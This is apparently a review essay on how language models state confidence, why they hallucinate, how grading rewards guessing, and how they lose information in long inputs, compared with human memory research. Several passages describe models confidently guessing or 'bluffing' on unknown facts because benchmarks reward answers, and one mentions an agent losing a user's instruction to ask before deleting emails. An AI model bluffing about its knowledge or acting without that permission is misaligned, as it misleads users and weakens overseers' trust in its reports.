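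The results depend on the choice of model at least as much as on the method. On the trivia questions, Claude Sonnet underestimated its score, while Gemini overestimated its own by almost a third of the questions. An average over models can therefore look better or worse than people, depending on which models the researchers included.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons are from 2024 and 2025. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for fifteen models on 200 private questions of four kinds. Some need spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others need exact arithmetic or the exact wording of a book, and the rest ask about things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

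They measured the models with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random between four options and always says 25% will score 0.1875 on average, because a quarter of the answers cost 0.75² each and the rest cost 0.25².

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute for each question, scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than the random guesser, including Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 even though it got 55% of the questions right. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and the volunteer was less accurate than either of the top two models (70.5%, against 76.0% and 82.7%). The volunteer had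 the lowest expected calibration error, at 5 points, compared with 7 for Claude Opus 4.6. One person is too small a sample to represent people in general, but the result shows that the best models of early 2026 could score about as well as a person.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, high-performing models tended to give 25% as their confidence but guessed right much more often than that. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

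Later results don't show steady progress for every developer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would complete tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. All were overconfident, by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew by two or three points because the models' predictions fell by less than their success rates. The hard-easy effect therefore persists in models from 2026, at least for tasks of this kind.

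A model's average confidence can also be reasonable even when its ratings don't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six leading models the task in its title. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or slightly misleading. Average confidence differed widely and reliably between models, so a high rating was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. People's confidence can be just as uninformative. On the trivia questions that Cash and colleagues used, people were no more likely to be more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one.

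A model's stated confidence may not be the best guide to whether it is wrong. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models complete 38 kinds of task and then give ratings from 1 to 10 for confidence and six other qualities, including effort, ability and how pleasant the task was. They scored each rating by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a better rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Effort or ability usually did better than confidence, while pleasantness was of little use. On the standard tasks, the best rating beat confidence by about 10 percentage points for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and by about 8 for open models. Confidence ratings were almost always too optimistic, and effort ratings were much less so.

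This complicates the suggestion that models can't draw on the experience of doing a task. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and effort still predicted errors after the researchers controlled for the length of the reply and an outside rating of difficulty. The effort ratings might reflect something about the model's own processing, or signs of trouble in the answer it has just written. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave the question open. Either way, models have some usable information about their mistakes that their confidence ratings don't reflect.

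### What a confident model does to its users

People can partly correct for another person's overconfidence by watching for signs of doubt, but a chatbot gives far fewer of them. Oppenheimer, a researcher on the Pictionary study, points out in the university's announcement that a furrowed brow or a slow reply can reveal doubt, and that people have practised reading such signs since birth.

Sun and colleagues tested how seeing a model's answer affects people's accuracy and confidence. Participants answered a question, gave their confidence, and could then revise both. Before revising, some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, some saw the answer with the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. Seeing an answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence, which started at about 4 points, increased by 4.2 points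 when they saw the answer alone and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence.

Nearly all of this came from people who started with below-average confidence. The model's answer alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, but it also raised their overconfidence by 7.0 points. When they also saw the model's confidence, their overconfidence rose by 14.1 points in total. People who were already confident barely changed their answers or their ratings.

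The least useful advice came from answers in which the model's confidence was between 80% and 90%. Seeing these answers made people no more accurate but increased their overconfidence by about 13 points, even when the model's confidence was hidden from them. A rating of 85% would sound fairly sure coming from a person, but when a model's ratings are almost always 95%, it suggests the answer may well be wrong. Users can't know this unless they have seen many of the model's ratings.

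*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) looked at the worst case by choosing questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while participants' confidence nearly doubled. It made no difference whether participants asked for the advice or the screen displayed it unasked. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones made them follow the advice less, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. The experiment shows that people may give up their own doubts when an assistant expresses none, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the advice was always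 wrong.

If confident replies make users surer of wrong answers, users may rate those replies highly, and post-training on their ratings would reinforce the model's confidence.

### What the shared pattern can show

Both inheritance and noise predict the hard-easy effect, so finding it in people and models doesn't show where it comes from in models. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* illustrates the problem, because it found the same relation between confidence and accuracy using two very different measures of confidence. Human experts and models were both right more often when they were more confident, but the experts rated how sure they were, while the models' confidence was calculated from the probabilities they assigned to two versions of a research summary.

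The round numbers and the personas suggest that models learned some of their ways of reporting confidence from people. But models' ratings crowd near the top of the scale, whereas people in the experiment by Sun and colleagues often said they were guessing. That crowding fits better with training that rewards sounding sure than with learning from people.

The strongest evidence that models' overconfidence is not entirely like people's is that, after a task, people lowered their estimates of their scores, while most models kept theirs the same or raised them. Results are more mixed when models get real feedback. Barkan and colleagues let models see their own earlier failures in the context window before deciding whether to take on further tasks in which failure was costly. Some became less overconfident and made much better decisions, but others didn't. All of them chose fairly sensibly given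 their own estimates of success, so their poor decisions came from estimates that were too high.

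## Why models state false things with confidence

A model may overestimate its chances of success because it has no better information about when it is wrong, or because the network contains that information but training has rewarded the model for answering anyway. Kalai and colleagues argue that both problems occur, at different stages of training. They say pretraining leaves gaps that models fill with plausible guesses, and later grading discourages models from saying "I don't know".

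### Rare facts and pretraining

A language model will produce false statements even if every statement in its training text is true. Text that begins "Adam Kalai was born on" nearly always continues with a date, so a model that predicts text well gives most of its probability to dates. The model can learn Albert Einstein's birthday because the training text repeats it many times. But if a person's birthday never appears in the text, the model can only spread its probability over 365 dates, and the date it produces will almost certainly be wrong.

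Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout their training text. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues use photographs of pets to show how such patterns differ from arbitrary facts. With enough examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will let it work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

To make this precise, they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can take this test if the experimenter counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it generates text then satisfies

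error rate ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − V/E − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model can't distinguish right dates from wrong ones, it misclassifies about half the test statements, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%.

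Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training penalty just by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large and it would predict text badly.

The number of errors depends on how many facts appear only once. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species. About 20% of further sightings should then be of species not yet on the list. By the same logic, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts corrections that, with 100 million birthday statements and a δ of zero, total about two percentage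 points, lowering the minimum to about 18%.

This is a minimum, and some errors have other causes. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though the titles of real ones usually appear in many places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Missing knowledge can't explain errors in counting letters either. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

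Hardly anyone knows Adam Kalai's birthday, but most people would admit that if asked. DeepSeek-V3 named three dates, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. The theory of rare facts explains why the model had no right answer to give, but not why an assistant that has been through post-training gives an answer at all.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scale could still rate "I don't know" below a passable reply that contained false statements.

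Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined to answer only 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

Their remedy is to take points off for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If the examiner wants an answer only from a model that is more than *t* confident, the right penalty is t / (1 − t), and a model with confidence *p* can expect to score

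p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should abstain. At 75% confidence both choices have an expected score of 0, and at 90% answering has an expected score of 0.6. Under ordinary grading, the 60% guess would have had an expected score of 0.6.

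All this shows that guessing gets the best score, which is not the same as showing that models learned to guess from the scores. Benchmarks influence models mostly at one remove, when developers use them to choose between training data, methods and versions. Damani and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a program grades a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. When only right answers earned a reward, calibration got worse. They then had the models state a confidence *q* with each answer and changed the reward to

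reward = y − (q − y)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier score, so a wrong answer costs 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. Calibration improved without any loss of accuracy. Grading can therefore cause overconfidence, as can the reward models that Leng and colleagues corrected. Neither experiment measures how much each contributes in commercial assistants.

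### Do models behave like students in an exam?

Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who guess on multiple-choice papers and bluff on written ones. People learn outside school that bluffing can embarrass them, but developers keep giving models exams. The comparison could be tested by deducting marks for wrong answers, as some exams do, such as India's JEE for engineering colleges. Students who know about the penalty have a reason to leave questions blank, and a model that guesses only because guessing raises its score should also hold back.

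In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They told the models in the prompt that abstaining would earn credit equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question.

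The exam comparison therefore explains only some of the guessing. Once students know that a wrong answer scores lower than a blank, they have no reason to bluff. If models still guess too much, either they overestimate their own accuracy or training has left them with a habit of answering that the instruction only partly overcomes. Students might also guess too much under these rules, but the experiment didn't test any students.

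A simple check identified the bad guesses much better. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives results for prompts that mentioned no penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
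|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about four wrong answers for every right one with GPT-5, and about two with Gemini 3 Pro. It used no outside information, so variation in a model's answers between attempts must be a usable sign that they may be wrong. However, the check lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

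Claude Opus 4.5 abstained without prompting on about a third of the questions, far more than the other models. When instructed always to guess, it raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so only about a quarter of the additional guesses were right, compared with more than half of the answers it had chosen to give. It therefore tended to abstain on questions it was less likely to get right, although it was still overconfident when errors were heavily penalized.

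### What models can detect about their own knowledge

Evidence of this kind of self-knowledge predates the exam experiment. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also asked models to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Separately, they trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question before proposing one. Both methods worked fairly well, though the trained models' predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

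OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 measured how well the model's token confidence was calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions. The expected calibration error was 0.7 points before post-training and 7.4 points after. Kalai and colleagues reprint the report's charts to support their claim that pretrained models are calibrated and that later training can change this. The summary of a talk about their work goes further and describes post-training as "destroying calibration".

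Much of the damage that training on human ratings does to a model's calibration is reversible. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model after this training and found that adjusting the temperature, which makes all the probabilities less extreme, largely repaired its calibration. Changing the temperature can't create information about which answers are right, so that information must have survived the training. In 2023, Tian and colleagues showed in *Just Ask for Calibration* that asking a model to state its confidence can also recover some of it. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token confidence, often with about half the calibration error. More recent studies disagree about which is more reliable.

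In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for signs that a model does not know something. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of simpler directions, only a few of them active at once. Some directions were active for athletes, films, cities and songs that the model could answer questions about, and others for ones it could not. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" directions, the chat version refused questions about famous people, and when they strengthened the "known" directions, it invented facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

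The researchers found these directions using autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the model learned to separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and that post-training connected this distinction to the decision to decline. The result is also evidence that models have some internal sign of what they don't know.

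In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One set of features makes the model decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names suppress that set. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

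However, a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. They attribute this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked the information to answer. People make a comparable mistake. In a 1992 experiment, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems and decide quickly whether they could remember each answer or would have to work it out. When a new problem combined familiar numbers with a different operation, people often thought they remembered the answer. In both cases, familiarity with part of the question leads to a mistaken sense of knowing the answer, though nothing in these experiments suggests that the mechanisms are alike.

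Models differ greatly in how well they use such signals. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. The share of names that models classified as if they were real species ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The full-size GPT-5 did slightly worse than gpt-5-nano, at 2.5%, so recognising an unfamiliar name evidently doesn't require a large store of knowledge. Invented names are also the easiest case, because everything about them is unknown, whereas the Karpathy error concerned a real person.

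### Measuring how often models guess

A benchmark that penalises guessing can show whether developers have made progress. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an independent testing company asked models 6,000 difficult questions on subjects from tax to software libraries. Each right answer earned a point, each wrong answer lost one, and abstentions scored zero. The company also publishes a hallucination rate, defined as

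wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, when it fails to give a right one. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 30 / 40, or 75%, although only 30% of its replies are wrong.

In November 2025, all but three of the models Artificial Analysis tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures), followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times Haiku's, although both were among the most accurate models.

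A year later, Google's models had the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In October, Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, which lowered most models' net scores. The hallucination rate should be less sensitive to this change, because questions that a model answers correctly don't count towards it. In any case, the fall among Google's models, from roughly 80% or more to 4% or 11%, is too large to attribute to the removal of a few easy questions.

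Other leading models still guess often. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version, but its published scores imply that when it didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time. The table shows the share of each kind of reply, calculated from the published figures, and the results of applying a heavier penalty. Carbon's shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

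| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score with 1 point off per error | 54 | 46 |
| Score with 3 points off per error | 45 | 2 |

Fable scores higher than Carbon if only right answers count, but lower if errors carry more than a small penalty. Someone who can easily check an answer might reasonably prefer Fable, while someone looking up a drug dose would be better off with Carbon. The comparison also shows that extensive knowledge doesn't by itself stop a model from guessing.

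A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that refused every question would score 0%. The rate is informative only alongside accuracy, which is why Carbon's result is more impressive than MiniCPM's.

### Errors in everyday use

The public mostly uses chatbots with web search and asks about more ordinary matters. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test closer to this kind of use. Every day for ten weeks, the charity's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots. They then assessed the replies to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID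 and support for asylum seekers.

Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The chatbots did worse when the correct answer had changed over time or varied from place to place. Some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. A few answers were inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. Full Fact asked 22 questions, which is enough to identify kinds of error but not to estimate how often they occur in general use.

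Most of these errors differ from guessing a birthday. An old benefit rate may appear thousands of times in the training text, so a model could reproduce it with high token confidence and give the same answer twice. Penalizing guesses or checking whether answers agree would do little to prevent this. The theory of rare facts doesn't cover such cases. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework Kalai and Vempala first used defines a fact by its presence in the source text and has no separate notion of truth. Under that definition, a faithfully copied but outdated figure isn't a hallucination, but a true statement missing from the source is.

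Some of the mistakes are about video footage rather than policy. Full Fact also found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. It also falsely claimed that a video the Metropolitan Police had shared of a crowd at a London rally showed an anti-lockdown protest from 2020.

### Confabulation or bluffing?

A model's confident false statements can be compared to human confabulation or bluffing. Patients who confabulate believe what they say, while a student who bluffs knows they don't have the answer and hopes for a mark. The two behaviours differ in whether the speaker knows that something is missing, and in whether the answer depends on what the speaker could gain.

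Neurologists distinguish spontaneous confabulation, in which patients volunteer false memories and may act on them, from provoked confabulation, in which people give false answers when asked about something they remember poorly. Provoked confabulation also occurs in healthy people. In 1987, Michael Kopelman found that their errors when recalling a story after a long delay resembled those of patients with memory disorders. A chatbot's false answer to a factual question more closely resembles provoked confabulation, since it follows a request for information.

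Researchers on language models use "confabulation" in another sense. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that are arbitrary or change between attempts. The three birthdays are a clear example. This definition describes the answers but leaves open whether anything in the model registers the lack of knowledge, which is how confabulation and bluffing differ.

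On rare facts, the evidence looks more like bluffing than confabulation. Models abstain more when errors are penalized more heavily, whereas a patient who sincerely believed a false memory would have no reason to withdraw it because an examiner had raised the penalty. Inconsistency among a model's answers to the same question also distinguishes many wrong answers from right ones, and directions inside Gemma separate known names from unknown ones. The Karpathy error, however, looks like confabulation, because the model's internal signals indicated that it could answer the question. The models that scored lower than they would have by leaving every answer blank could be doing either.

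Bluffing usually implies an intention to make someone believe something, and none of these experiments shows that models have such an intention. Training that rewards right answers and never penalises wrong ones can make a model more likely to guess, even if it doesn't represent the examiner or the mark. A better human comparison may be a pupil who has been drilled never to leave a blank and keeps filling in answers after the rules change. The pupil and the model then have the same incentive, although the pupil can understand the new rule and explain why they ignored it.

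Internal measurements could help decide the doubtful cases. Researchers could tell a model that errors carry a heavy penalty, collect the questions it still gets wrong, and check whether its features for known or unknown names are active on them. If the "unknown" features are active, the model has represented the name as unknown and answered anyway. If the "known" features are active, heavier penalties are unlikely to help unless training also makes these features more accurate.

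## Is losing information in a long text like forgetting?

A model that invents a birthday probably never learned the right one. But models also get facts wrong that the user has just supplied in a contract, a long report or a set of search results. Users tend to call this forgetting, and the word fits when the software has removed the passage before the model received the text. Sometimes, though, the full passage is still there and the model answers as if it weren't.

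### When the text is gone

If a text is too long for the context window, one common solution is to cut out the middle. The software in *HeadMem* (2026), which tests ways of storing a long text compactly for later questions, does this to any input longer than the model's window minus 512 tokens. If the window holds 8,192 tokens and the text has 20,000, the software can keep 7,680. If it keeps equal parts from each end, it removes the middle 12,320 tokens, or about 62% of the text. The model will then do well on questions about the beginning and the end and badly on the rest. A graph of its results would resemble the serial position curve from human memory research, but only because the middle of the text was removed.

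No reminder or better question can bring back the missing part of the text. The closest human equivalent is a memory that is no longer stored, which decay theory supposes can happen, though a reader whose copy is missing pages is in much the same position.

Like human memory, a summary keeps the gist and drops the wording, but what people remember usually includes whatever mattered most to them. Someone who had promised to ask before deleting any email would probably remember the promise long after forgetting its wording. Summer Yue reported that compaction lost the instruction itself. A summary keeps what the summarising program treated as important at the time, which may not include what matters later.

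A wrong answer doesn't show whether the passage was missing from the model's input. Asking the model to quote the passage can help, because a model that quotes an obscure passage exactly must have it in the input. If the model can't quote it, the passage may be missing, or the model may have failed to find it.

### How people remember a list

Psychologists often measure the serial position curve with free recall, in which people hear a list of words and write down the ones they remember in any order. Bennet Murdock did this in 1962 with lists of 10 to 40 words. People remembered the last few words best and the first few fairly well. They did about equally badly on the words in between, and longer lists mostly just made this flat middle part of the curve longer.

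Different things affect recall at the two ends of the curve. In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz gave people lists of 15 words and sometimes made them count aloud before writing anything down. Thirty seconds of counting removed the advantage of the last words but not of the first. Reading the words more slowly improved recall of the early and middle words but barely affected the last few. The usual explanation was that people repeat the first words to themselves until they know them well, and still have the last words in mind when the list ends.

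In 1974, Robert Bjork and William Whitten gave people a distracting task after every item as well as at the end, and the last items regained their advantage in recall. This advantage seems to depend partly on how recent the last items are compared with the others, and not only on what people still have in mind.

A model's results can therefore form the same curve as people's without following the same pattern. The pattern would match only if each end of the curve also responded to changed conditions as it does in people. Waiting has no effect on a model, so the closest equivalent to counting aloud is putting unrelated text between the list and the question.

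### Answers in the middle of a long input

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made the comparison with the human curve well known among AI researchers in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and put 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages before each one. Only one passage in each set contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain it. The researchers then varied where the passage with the answer appeared among the others.

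The table shows accuracy with 20 passages, by the position of the correct passage. For comparison, it also shows accuracy with no passages and with only the correct one.

| Model | None | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Only the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 76% | 57% | 54% | 55% | 63% | 88% |
| Claude 1.3 | 48% | 60% | 56% | 57% | 57% | 60% | 76% |
| MPT-30B | 32% | 54% | 52% | 52% | 53% | 56% | 82% |
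| LongChat-13B | 35% | 69% | 57% | 55% | 53% | 55% | 83% |

GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages. That result made the paper famous, but adding passages hurt some models more than the answer's position did. Claude 1.3's accuracy fell 16 points when 19 other passages accompanied the right one, even with the right one in the best position. Moving it to the worst position lowered accuracy by only four more points. For MPT-30B, the added passages lowered accuracy by 26 points and the change in position by less than five.

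The curves also differ from the human one. People who start writing as soon as the list ends remember the last words best. GPT-3.5, however, did 13 points better when the answer came first than when it came last, and LongChat gained very little from having the answer at the end.

In a simpler test, the models had to look up a random code in a list and return the code paired with it. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect. A version of GPT-3.5 with a larger context window got only 45.6% right when the pair was at the worst position in a list of 300, but it got everything right when the researchers put the question both before and after the list. Without the repetition, the model processes the whole list before it reaches the question. People also read differently when they know what they are looking for, but they can reread the text once they hear the question. Repeating the question helped little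 with the Wikipedia passages.

MPT-30B already showed the curve before post-training, with a gap of nearly ten points between the best and worst positions. Post-training reduced the gap to about four points. The curve also varied with model size. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, the smallest used information at the end best and showed almost no advantage for the beginning, while the two larger ones used information at both ends better than information in the middle.

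Later tests found other patterns. *HELMET* (2024) placed the answer at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with the middle than with the start. For *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), researchers trained Mistral 7B on questions about segments of roughly 128 tokens, placed anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and largely overcame the weakness in the middle. They thought the weakness arose because ordinary training on long texts doesn't teach a model well enough that any position may matter.

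Murdock's curve kept its shape from lists of 10 words to lists of 40, but in models the shape depends on the length of the text, the size of the model, its training and the task. Some models have neglected the middle, as people do, but these results don't show that models follow the same pattern as people when conditions change.

### When the question uses different words

In the standard test of long inputs, a model must answer a question about one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long unrelated text, the "haystack". Leading models have scored almost perfectly on this for years. But the question usually shares words with the needle, so a model can find the answer by matching words.

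In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the needle, the sentence needed to answer it. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, a model has to use the fact that Kiasma is in Helsinki. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on such questions in short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. It was one of the best models; all but two of those tested fell to less than half their short-text scores. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that the relevant passage in a long text is harder to find through attention when no matching words point to it.

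This resembles retrieval failure in people. In 1966 Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had people learn lists of words that belonged to categories such as animals. People who couldn't recall a word often could once they had the name of its category. A question that mentions the museum gives a model a similar cue.

The parallel is closer than it is for the serial position curve, because changing the cue changes the result in both cases. But a question about Helsinki also requires general knowledge. Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber calculate in *Context Rot* (2025) that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require it. GPT-4o answered almost all the questions in short texts, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the decline in long ones, but having to search and infer at the same time might.

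To test the effect of wording more directly, Hong, Troynikov and Huber wrote eight needles for each of two questions. Each needle answered its question, but some were much closer to it in meaning than others, as measured by five programs that compare texts. In short texts, the better models could find even the least similar needles. As the text grew, accuracy fell for all of them, and it fell faster when the needle was less like the question. The needle's position made no notable difference across the 11 places they tried.

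Hong, Troynikov and Huber work for Chroma, a company that sells software for picking out relevant passages, so evidence that long inputs are unreliable suits their business. They have published their code, though, and the 18 models they tested came from four outside developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Similar passages and outdated values

Passages that resemble the right one can also lower a model's accuracy. One needle in *Context Rot* is the narrator's statement that the best writing tip they received from a college classmate was to write every week. The researchers added near misses, such as the best tip from a college professor and the worst advice from a classmate. One near miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was greater in longer texts. Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models tended to give a wrong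 one confidently.

Psychologists would call this interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, studied proactive interference, in which older information disrupts memory for newer information. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories. The values for "visual art", for example, might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, then seascape, with updates to other categories in between. At the end, the models had to give the latest value for each category.

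The number of updates per category, *n*, ranged from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly in line with its logarithm:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log₂ n

A model therefore lost about the same number of points, *b*, each time the number of updates doubled. If it lost 15 points between 25 and 50 updates, it would lose about 15 more between 50 and 100. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, and all but one had fallen to zero by 400 updates. The largest models still did fairly well at that point.

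The mistakes suggest that old values were competing with new ones. At first, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the final update. With more updates, the wrong answers came from further back, and eventually the models also gave values that had never appeared. But the smooth decline depended on the order of the updates. When the researchers stopped shuffling them, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates, which differed between models, and then collapsed.

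Adding updates also lengthens the text, so Wang and Sun ran another version that kept the stream's length fixed and changed only the number of categories in the question. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right when asked for two categories and less than 5% right when asked for all 46, so the length of the text can't be the whole explanation. The test doesn't completely isolate interference, though, because reporting 46 values also requires more searches and a longer answer.

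Across 30 open models, larger ones tended to resist interference better, but the length of the context window had no significant effect.

People also suffer from proactive interference, but Wang and Sun cite a 2009 study by Oberauer and Vockenberg in which the harm levelled off after a certain amount of old information. They suggest that people detach outdated values from a category before storing new ones, and that models have no such mechanism. But the levelling off in people must come from much smaller tasks, because nobody could listen to a stream of 18,400 values, with 400 updates per category, and report the latest value for all 46 categories. A person with the stream on paper could find the latest values by starting at the bottom and reading upwards. The model also has the text in front of it, but makes mistakes like those of someone working from memory.

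Remedies provide a better comparison because they show whether the same things reduce interference in people and in language models. Two are well established in people. The first is changing the material. In the 1960s and 1970s, Delos Wickens and colleagues gave people several short lists from a single category, such as fruits. Recall got worse from list to list, then recovered when the next list came from another category. The second is telling people to forget the old items, which reduced interference in a 2014 study by Festini and Reuter-Lorenz.

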